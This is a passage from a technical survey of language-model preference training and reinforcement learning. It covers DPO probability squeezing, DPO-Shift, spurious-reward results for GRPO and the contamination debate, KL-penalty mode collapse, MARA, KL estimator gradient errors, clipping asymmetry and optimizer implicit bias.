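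The source of the rejected responses therefore matters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* uses this to explain why DPO often works better on the current policy's own responses than on responses from elsewhere. The policy seldom generates text to which it assigns very low probability, so its own rejected responses cause less squeezing. For data from elsewhere, the work proposes training on the rejected responses as well before DPO starts, to raise their probability. Other responses then lose probability more slowly during DPO. The drawback is that the model is first trained to write the responses that DPO will teach it to avoid.

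However, using the policy's own responses isn't enough. In the refusal experiment, each model wrote both responses itself, and refusals still collapsed. Squeezing explains this poorly, while similarity between the responses fits well. Squeezing and similarity are probably separate problems, and a dataset can avoid one and still have the other.

DPO's push weakens slowly as the gap grows. In the example at the start of this section, the rejected response has become about 66 million times less likely, yet the push on it is still 40% as strong as at the beginning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* finds the same problem with "easy negatives" in models that read images. The loss on these pairs is already small, but the rejected response's contribution to the gradient stays large and noisy.

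### Pushing less hard, and what that costs

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

```
loss = log(1 + exp(−β{ [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − f·[log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] }))
```

The toy model from the first section shows the trade-off. It had gradients g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), and the first step now moves the parameters in the direction g_w − f·g_l:

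| f | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.5 | +1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Lowering f helps preserve the preferred response's probability but leaves a smaller gap, and at 0.3 the step favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues derived the same trade-off in general and measured it on UltraFeedback with Llama 3-8B, before any preference training. For 71.4% of pairs, a lower f would make the preferred response more likely than a DPO step would, and for 81.7% it would narrow the gap. They recommend values of f close to 1, but the preferred response can still lose probability at such values, as it does in the toy model at 0.9.

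The factor also breaks DPO's derivation, because Z(x) cancels only when both rewards have the same weight. With f below 1, a term (1 − f)·β·log Z(x) remains, and the DPO-Shift loss leaves it out. So a reader can no longer use the original theory to say which policy minimizes the loss. In practice the change seems to help. Yang and colleagues report that Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B did better with DPO-Shift than with DPO on MT-Bench and in a win-rate test they designed.

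Some of the pairs in UltraFeedback are strange. In one, the preferred and rejected answers are both "Female." The two gradients cancel under DPO, so the pair has no effect, but DPO-Shift makes the answer more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* also softens the push on rejected responses and reports much less squeezing. But that push may be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's update into the part that raises preferred responses and the part that lowers rejected ones. Early in training, the lowering part opposed the direction in which the model eventually moved. Later, it helped shape the model's behaviour on prompts unlike the training prompts. The paper suggests this may be one reason DPO generalizes better than supervised training. If so, a loss that weakens the push throughout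 training could lose some of that benefit.

### Random rewards that raised maths scores

GRPO depends on the starting model in a more surprising way. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the GRPO code and settings the same and changed the rule for assigning a reward of 1. The starting model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with extra mathematical pretraining. Before GRPO training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

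| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the starting model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues trained only on questions where the starting model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the policy for giving that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were nearly right, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning.

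On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, the random and wrong rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. The same loss with the same uninformative rewards therefore helped one family of models but not others.

Shao and colleagues attribute the training effect of coin-flip rewards to the clip. When half the answers earn a reward at random, each answer is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so without the clip the average push on every token should be zero. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one rises above 1 + ε, the clip removes any further upward push but leaves the downward ones. Below 1 − ε, it removes any further downward push but leaves the upward ones.

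With ε = 0.2, a token whose old probability was 0.05 gets pushed back when its new probability leaves the range from 0.04 to 0.06. A token that started at 0.90 gets pushed back up if it falls below 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is impossible for a probability. Likely tokens therefore have a lower limit but no effective upper limit, and random updates tend to make them even more likely. On this account, GRPO with random rewards strengthens whatever the model already does often.

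Shao and colleagues tested this by turning off the clip, and also by making only one update per round of sampling, so that the ratios stayed at 1. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance. *DeepSeekMath*'s recipe of one update per round would also have removed the effect, without changing the loss.

### Whether the habit is a good one

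Strengthening a model's habit helps only if the habit is useful. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

That accounts for only part of the gain. If every answer had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points with no training. The reward for boxed answers stopped helping when Shao and colleagues gave it only to answers without Python. But the reward for wrong answers worked just as well on MATH-500 with the same restriction, so other habits must matter too. Learning to repeat itself less may be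 one of them.

The same habit of writing code is harmful in a closely related model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. It wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped using code. Making it start its answers with Python cut its score from 41.6% to 22.2%. The same requirement cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which never wrote code on its own, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

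### How much of the gain was real?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had understated how good the models were before training. They took their comparison figures partly from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which aimed to measure such models more reliably. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they put accuracy before training at 64.3%, compared with 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. Against the higher baseline, the model trained on coin-flip rewards gained 6.5 points, and the model rewarded for boxed answers ended up slightly worse than it started.

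This subtraction uses scores from two different ways of testing. A commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM* pointed out that a better test might raise the trained models' scores by the same 15 points. Chandak and colleagues, who wrote the post, agreed that someone should test all the models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models weren't public.

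Shao and colleagues' own results give the objection some support. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did. A starting score that changes this much with an irrelevant prompt is an unreliable baseline for measuring gains. The reported gains also changed between versions. An early account on the blog Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gave 19.8 points for rewarding boxed answers and 15.8 for random rewards, whereas the paper reports a larger gain for random rewards.

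Oertell, Zhan and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on the same model and found that GRPO improved it with one random seed and made it worse with another. Two alternative losses, RLOO and REBEL, left it unchanged, as expected when the rewards carry no information. These results support the idea that something in GRPO's formula responds to noise, but they don't show that the effect is reliably helpful.

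The model may also have seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's web-scale training data probably included popular benchmarks, so random rewards might prompt the model to recall answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which couldn't have leaked, only correct rewards improved the model consistently. Shao and colleagues' results on competition exams are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised scores by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ends, rewards other than correct ones changed scores by between -0.4 and +4.5 points.

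*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes its conclusion. Chen et al., in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree that leaked problems are the whole explanation. They found that clipping under random rewards makes the policy more confident, but that this alone doesn't improve its answers. They also offer a model of how random rewards could help without contamination, and argue that their training questions do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources.

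In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". That seems right. The evidence that random rewards teach mathematics is weak. There is much stronger evidence that the starting model changes what GRPO does, because it doesn't depend on what caused the 21-point gain.

### The same losses on worse data

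*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) varied the quality of the data. The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot because a simulator can compute the true reward, which nobody can do for a chat model. The robot had already learned to walk and now had to walk without using one leg. It scored 1,700 on this task before training, and a robot trained directly on the task scored 3,900.

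Each dataset had 1,280 pairs of recorded walks. In the clean one, every pair had one walk from the old robot and one from the better one. In the mixed one, each walk came from either robot at random, so about half the pairs had two walks from the same robot. The noisy ones had some of their labels swapped. Alfano and colleagues tuned each loss separately for each dataset and averaged the results over 25 runs.

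| Loss | Clean | Mixed | 10% of labels swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| CPO (a preference loss plus imitation) | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| Imitation of preferred walks only | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| Linear loss | 3,774 | 2,841 | 3,617 | 1,569 |

Among the established losses, SimPO did best on clean and mixed data but far worse than any other when 30% of the labels were swapped. You can work out part of the effect of noise from the formula. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the average DPO loss on a pair is lowest at βρ = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for 10% and 0.85 for 30%. So noise at these levels should weaken the preference without reversing it, and the same should hold for SimPO, whose loss is similar. This calculation doesn't explain why the robot's score ended up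 thousands of points below where it started.

The linear loss matched or beat DPO on all four datasets, although it differs only by a tuned weight from the constant-slope baseline that failed on summaries for Rafailov and colleagues. The difference in results may come from how much of the possible behaviour the data covers. Alfano and colleagues used an automatic search to find losses that worked even better on the robot, but several of these did badly on language models. They suspect that the recorded walks cover most of what the robot can do, while any preference dataset covers a tiny part of what a language model can write, so a loss that keeps pushing the model can go wrong in far more ways.

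Changing the dataset also changed the results for language models. In one experiment, Gemma-7B was trained with DPO and SimPO on two public preference datasets and scored by how often its answers beat GPT-4's. Switching from the first dataset to the second raised DPO's win rate from 30.7% to 37.9% but lowered SimPO's from 32.5% to 27.3%, with standard errors under 2 points. Each method's loss code, the starting model and the test were the same for both datasets.

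### What you can compute before training

Someone with the loss, the data and the starting model can compute much more than someone with the loss alone. For each preference pair, two gradients give the direction of the first update, as in Yang and colleagues' measurements on UltraFeedback. CHES ranks the pairs by risk with less compute, but it doesn't show how many are safe to keep. Razin and colleagues trained on the filtered sets and found that keeping 15% of the pairs was acceptable but keeping more was not.

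For GRPO, the starting model's token probabilities show which tokens can become more likely without being limited by the clip. A few hundred sampled answers would also have shown that writing more code was likely to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B and hurt Qwen2.5-7B. But this requires knowing to look for code, and Shao and colleagues did so only after the scores surprised them.

It is much harder to compute which responses will gain the probability that others lose. Razin and colleagues studied refusals partly because a judge can easily label the model's responses as harmless or harmful once it has written them.

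## Regularization terms and mode collapse

Developers add a regularizer to a loss to limit the effects of the other terms. In language-model training, the regularizer is usually the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. Developers add it partly to keep the model's answers varied, as Tang and Munos (2025) note in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. But the GRPO variant DAPO removes the penalty, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says this promotes exploration, which should also make answers more varied.

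Both choices should prevent mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few responses even though others are just as good. Whether a KL penalty prevents it depends on numbers that can't be inferred from the penalty's name.

### The exact optimum

To derive the optimum behind DPO, we can rewrite reward minus β times the KL divergence for a single prompt in two steps:

```
objective = Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]
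          = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] )
          = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

where π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z
```

The first step moves the reward inside the logarithm. The second divides by Z, the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the remaining KL divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*.

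The ratio between the probabilities of two answers a and b is then:

```
π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )
```

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If they earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for every β. If the rarer answer earns 0.1 more, its share depends heavily on β:

| β | Rarer answer's share, equal rewards | Rarer answer's share, 0.1 more reward |
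|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23% |
| 0.046 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.96% |

When β = 0.01 and the common answer's reward is 0.1 lower than an alternative's, the optimal policy almost never gives the common answer, even if nobody would care about that difference.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) bases its argument on this ratio. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, 0.1 more reward makes an answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative with the same probability under the reference model. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus doesn't help, because that is the same objective with a uniform reference model.

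The researchers also used the ratio to predict the β at which the policy's preference would switch between two tokens. In a toy problem with 100 possible tokens, one good token earned a reward of 0.75 and another, less likely under the reference policy, earned 1. The rewards differed by 0.25 and the reference log-probabilities by 1.9, so the two tokens should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.132. In training, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In this case, someone who knew the formula, the rewards and the reference probabilities could predict the outcome of training well.

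*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response keeps a probability above zero. This is true if collapse means that a response's probability falls to exactly zero, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice either. The two papers agree on the mathematics but use "collapse" in different senses.

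When correct answers receive equal rewards, the optimum keeps them in exactly the proportions they had under the reference model, so "designed to mode collapse" is a little too strong for this case. Those proportions may be very uneven, since the log-probabilities of two long solutions can easily differ by 20, a ratio of about 500 million to one. But the reference model already had that imbalance, and the objective does not correct it.

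### Changing the reward to keep several answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change of about two lines, which they call MARA. Among the sampled responses whose reward reaches a threshold, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, z. Every response y above the threshold then gets this reward instead of its own:

```
new reward(y) = r(z) + β·( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )
```

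In the example with equal rewards of 1 and β = 0.1, the rarer answer now receives a reward of 1 + 0.1·log 9 = 1.22. The increase exactly offsets its lower reference probability, so the optimum becomes 50:50.

In a test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number, across a range of β values. With MARA, the model learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs.

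A second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests. The reward in this table comes from a reward model not used in training, and the number of distinct ideas is estimated from ten answers to each prompt.

| Training | Reward | Distinct ideas | Diversity of meaning | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 | 0.413 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 | 0.497 |
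| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 | 0.514 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 | 0.543 |
| MARA, KL divergence reversed | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 | 0.568 |

The number of distinct ideas has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the reversed version has a noticeable lead over GRPO, and that lead is less than two standard errors of the difference. Neither version beat GRPO on diversity of meaning. MARA's results are more mixed than the project's web page claims. The page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), says that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, "exactly as the theory predicts". In one of the project's drug-design tasks, MARA found more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but they fell into fewer structurally distinct groups (59 against 67).

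MARA cancels the reference model's influence only on responses that score well, and if the reward model is flawed, these will include some bad ones that it overrates. MARA also gives higher rewards to longer responses, because they usually have lower log-probabilities. At β = 0.001, a correct answer whose log-probability is 100 lower than that of z receives an extra 0.1 reward.

### Collapse on the way to the optimum

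The test with 1 and 2 only partly fits the theory. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s for any β. Most collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, so a few presumably settled on 2. The optimum can't explain a run that ends with only 2s, and it explains one that ends with only 1s if the starting model almost never wrote 2, in which case there was little variety to lose.

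The update rule can produce such a collapse by itself. Take a toy policy with three answers, each with its own logit, and no KL term. Two answers are right and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong one has 0.2. Any split between the right answers is optimal as long as the wrong one disappears. With rewards of 1 and 0, both right answers have an advantage of 0.2 over the average reward of 0.8. But the policy writes the common one three times as often, so its logit rises three times as fast, by 0.12 against 0.04 per unit of step size. If training follows the average gradient in tiny steps, the ratio between the right answers changes like this:

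| Share of answers that are right | Ratio of the two right answers |
|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 99% | 10 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 31 to 1 |

A KL penalty would eventually bring the ratio back to 3 to 1, but with a small β its effect is weak, and a run may stop long before then. Real training also uses a few samples at a time, so the rarer answer can get ahead early by chance, which would explain runs that end on 2.

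*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, says that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This is true of the optimum when rewards differ and β is small. The toy calculation shows that the algorithm can also cause collapse that is absent from the optimum.

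The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* observes that ordinary training keeps reinforcing the better action for as long as the policy sometimes takes a worse one. It proposes an update that compares each reward with the model's prediction for that action, so that reinforcement stops once the predictions are accurate.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy, which compensates for common outcomes being sampled more often. The policy should then give each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. But if you read the formula literally, p cancels when you average r(o)/p(o) over outcomes sampled from p. This leaves the sum of all the rewards, which has zero gradient because it doesn't depend on the policy. The method can only work if the program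 treats the p in the denominator as a constant when it computes the gradient, which the printed objective doesn't show.

### Falling entropy and the clip

In reasoning training, researchers usually see mode collapse as a rapid fall in the policy's entropy, called entropy collapse. *DAPO* (2025) reports it in early runs with both PPO and GRPO, where some groups of sampled answers were nearly identical. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the group provides no reward signal for GRPO to train on.

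Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a curve to the relation between entropy H and benchmark score R:

```
R = b − a·exp(H)
```

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As entropy falls to zero, the score approaches b − a, so the fit implies a ceiling that you can estimate early in a run. If a were 10 points, the score would rise by 9.1 points as entropy fell from 0.7 to 0.1, and by only 1.1 more as it fell from 0.1 to zero. You can't derive this curve from the loss code, because both constants have to be measured during training. The fit also doesn't show that a method that keeps entropy high would stay on the same curve.

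Their explanation for the fall in entropy matches the toy policy above. As *PEAR* (2025) summarizes it, updates systematically reduce entropy when they raise the probability of responses that are already likely and have a high advantage.

The DAPO researchers attribute the collapse to GRPO's clip. As the experiments with random rewards showed, its upper limit restricts probability increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones. The researchers' remedy, Clip-Higher, sets the upper limit separately and raises it. They left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

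The limit applies to each round of sampling, so it slows the rise of a rare token's probability but doesn't stop it. If a token reaches the limit every time, its probability takes 22 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 with an upper ε of 0.2, and 16 rounds with 0.28. *DAPO* reports clearly higher entropy and more varied samples with the higher limit, a larger effect than those numbers alone might suggest. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that raising the limit helped retain entropy, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same asymmetry in its title. People usually describe the clip as a way to keep updates small, which doesn't suggest that its upper half narrows the policy while its lower half widens it.

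*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage but blocks the gradient through it, so the term only changes how strongly training reinforces the tokens that the policy sampled. A reader who saw the word "entropy" might mistake the term for an ordinary entropy bonus, which directly pushes the policy towards more even probabilities.

### Preferences that look certain

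DPO can collapse for a reason specific to the method. As preferences approach certainty, a larger β fails to keep the policy closer to the reference model, even though β comes from the KL penalty in DPO's derivation. Azar and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of people prefer the first response, the difference in reward is log(p/(1 − p)). Putting that into the optimum multiplies the ratio of the two responses by (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β. Azar and colleagues proposed the squared loss IPO as an alternative. In the form used earlier, its average over labels is lowest at βρ = 2p − 1. For two responses that start out equally likely, with β = 0.1, the ratios at the optimum are:

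| Share preferring the first response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion to 1 | 2,981 to 1 |
| 99% | about 10²⁰ to 1 | 18,034 to 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 22,026 to 1 |

When all labels favor the same response, DPO's ratio has no limit for any β, whereas raising β to 1 reduces IPO's ratio to 2.7 to 1. Unanimous labels are common even when opinion is divided. If 60% of people would choose the first response, three annotators will all choose it 22% of the time. β therefore reliably limits the distance from the reference model under IPO but not under DPO. In GPT-4's LRML, β also determines where the loss pushes in the wrong direction.

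Annotators' tastes can also narrow the policy. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour familiar, typical text, so preference data rewards typical answers even when unusual ones are as good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly describes the resulting collapse as a problem in the data, not just the algorithm.

A simple model of annotators' taste for text that is likely under the reference model adds α·log π_ref(y) to the reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimum then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α = β = 0.1, 9:1 odds between two equally good answers become 81:1. If β is 0.01 instead, they become about 31 billion:1. The loss code is the same whether or not the annotators have this taste, so a reader would have to look for it in the labels.

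Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the prompt, not the training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, you ask for five with their probabilities, then pick one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this no better than asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the simple request covered 92.8% of the answers the researchers were looking for, and Zhang and colleagues' original prompt covered 77.6%. Much of that gap came from putting the instruction in the system prompt, since the simple request covered only 76.3% when placed there. Both prompts recover variety that ordinary sampling misses, so at least some of the alternatives are still in the network after training.

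### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

So far the penalty has been the one in the formula. Programs can't compute the KL divergence exactly, because that would mean adding up terms over every possible response, so they estimate it from responses that the policy samples. With d = log π(y) − log π_ref(y), Tang and Munos compare three estimates:

```
plain:             d
variance-reduced:  d + exp(−d) − 1
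squared:           d²/2
```

The plain and variance-reduced estimates of the KL divergence are both correct on average, and GRPO uses the variance-reduced one because it is less noisy. The squared estimate is wrong on average, but it is the only one of the three that gives the right gradient when you put it in a loss and apply automatic differentiation.

Suppose the policy gives two answers 0.5 each, the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and a single logit controls the first answer's probability. Working out the averages by hand gives:

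| | Average value | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.511 | −0.549 |
| Plain | 0.511 | 0 |
| Variance-reduced | 0.511 | −0.400 |
| Squared | 0.734 | −0.549 |

Differentiating a KL divergence estimate computed from sampled responses can give the wrong gradient. A change in the policy affects both how often the policy writes each response and d, the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for that response. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the change in frequency. If the estimate is the plain average of d, the remaining gradient averages to zero. A program that uses this estimate as its penalty will plot the correct KL divergence but, on average, do nothing to reduce it.

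The variance-reduced estimate does restrain the policy, but by accident. Its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. (Papers call this divergence "forward" or "reverse", and GX-Chen and colleagues use the words the opposite way round from Tang and Munos.) With this penalty the optimum has a different form:

```
π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))
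```

Λ is the number, greater than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, where the rarer answer earns 0.1 more, the mistake raises that answer's share from 23% to 32% at β = 0.1 and lowers it from 99.96% to 91% at β = 0.01, so the policy moves further in the first case and less far in the second. With equal rewards, the ratio is still 9 to 1.

The pull against collapse also varies between groups of answers. If the policy gives the common answer 99.9% of the time, the variance-reduced estimate produces an average pull about 20 times as strong as the true KL divergence would. But nearly all of that pull comes from the rare answer, which appears once in 1,000 samples, so most groups produce almost none of it.

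Whole responses pose a further problem because programs usually add up a penalty for each token, which ignores how an early token can lead the model into text where it and the reference model disagree. Tang and Munos found these problems in widely used open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

Their experiments show when the error matters. In a toy problem with 100 possible answers, the plain estimate let the KL divergence grow as the policy drifted at random, and the variance-reduced one converged to a policy other than the intended optimum. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, the variance-reduced and correct versions reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two divergences were nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter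 model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy started much further from its reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while the variance-reduced version made little progress. Someone who knows calculus can find this error by reading the code, but needs to know how far the policy will move to judge whether the error is worth fixing.

Even a correct penalty can harm training if the reference model is too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied agents whose reference policy imitates an expert and samples actions from a bell curve. For two bell curves of equal width σ whose centres are a distance m apart, the KL divergence is m²/(2σ²). With m = 0.1, narrowing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the penalty from 0.5 to 50. When the researchers narrowed the reference policy without changing its average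 actions, the gradients exploded and training became unstable, although the penalty was meant to speed up learning.

### How much variety reinforcement learning removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared the output diversity of versions of a model family after each stage of training. In the version that answers directly, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That was the largest loss from any single stage other than supervised training. Because supervised training can remove even more, low diversity doesn't prove that the reinforcement-learning objective caused it. The version that reasons at length went through the same three kinds of training but lost its diversity at a different stage.

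Diversity of meaning fell, while diversity of wording stayed stable or even increased. GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment shows the same pattern under every loss function they tried. A developer who counted distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the answers more diverse.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the runs with the most severe entropy collapse also had the worst calibration, meaning the largest mismatch between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

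For reasoning models, researchers often measure variety with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, try to explain why training often raises Pass@1 but lowers Pass@k for large k. In their account, most updates go to problems that the model can already solve if it has enough attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 12.5% of attempts and a harder one in 1%, and training changes these to 100% and 0.1%:

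| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, average of the two | 6.8% | 50% |
| Pass@32, easier problem | 98.6% | 100% |
| Pass@32, harder problem | 27.5% | 3.2% |
| Pass@32, average of the two | 63% | 52% |

One success in a group of eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, and at that rate Pass@32 is already close to 100%. GRPO still trains on such a group and gives its one correct answer a large advantage. Chen and colleagues add that a fall in average Pass@k doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others.

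### A regularizer that researchers understood by watching it

Co-Reyes and colleagues used a search to evolve the loss 0.1·Q + (Q − Y)², which has a regularizing effect that nobody designed. Q is the value estimate, and its target Y is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The researchers named the loss DQNReg after DQN, the standard method, which uses only the squared error.

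DQN tends to overestimate action values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) traces this to the step that picks the next action with the highest estimated value, because that estimate is often too high by chance. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher estimate is +0.5 on average. The paper's method, double DQN, reduces this overestimation.

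Co-Reyes and colleagues plotted the value estimates during training against the true values, which they computed from a hand-designed optimal policy. DQN often overestimated the values. Double DQN started too low and then converged to the true values. DQNReg stayed well below the true values throughout, but it matched or beat the other methods on all the training and test tasks of the same kinds. On some of the test tasks, the other methods never earned any reward. On the Atari game Road Runner, DQNReg scored 65,516, compared with 44,127 for double DQN, although the comparison scores came from earlier papers.

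Some of this was predictable. The extra term pulls each estimate 0.05 below its target, which has the same effect as lowering every reward by 0.05 under DQN. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accurate network would undershoot the true value by 0.91 over 20 steps and by 5 in a task that never ends. The estimates should therefore never converge to the true values, and the plots show that they did not.

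The reason the low estimates help is less clear. Co-Reyes and colleagues credit the reduced overestimation, but taking 0.05 off every reward also penalizes each step, which favours short routes to a goal. In a maze with no reward until the end, the penalty also lowers the value of actions the agent has already tried, so the agent is more likely to try others. That could explain why only DQNReg solved some of the mazes. The same penalty could hurt performance in a task where each further step earns less than 0.05, because the agent would do better to end the episode early.

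Another loss from the search, DQNClipped, switches between the usual squared error and lowering Q. You can work out the conditions for each from the code, but Co-Reyes and colleagues had to log the training runs to learn that the squared error alone was active about 95% of the time, and that the loss lowered Q mostly near the start, when overestimation is worst.

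## How the optimizer and the implementation change the result

A loss can have many minimizers, or none at finite parameter values. In either case, the optimizer determines which model training produces. Researchers have worked out exactly how it does this for linear classifiers.

### Where different optimizers end up

A classifier with weights w labels an input x positive if w·x is above zero and negative otherwise. The logistic loss on an example with label y (+1 or −1) is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))), which is the DPO loss with y(w·x) in place of βρ. If some w labels every training example correctly, doubling it lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes the loss. Many boundaries between the classes can bring the loss as close to zero as you like.

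Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The loss has no term for that distance, but its slope on an example shrinks exponentially as the example's score grows, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually supply almost all of the gradient. The limit doesn't depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough.

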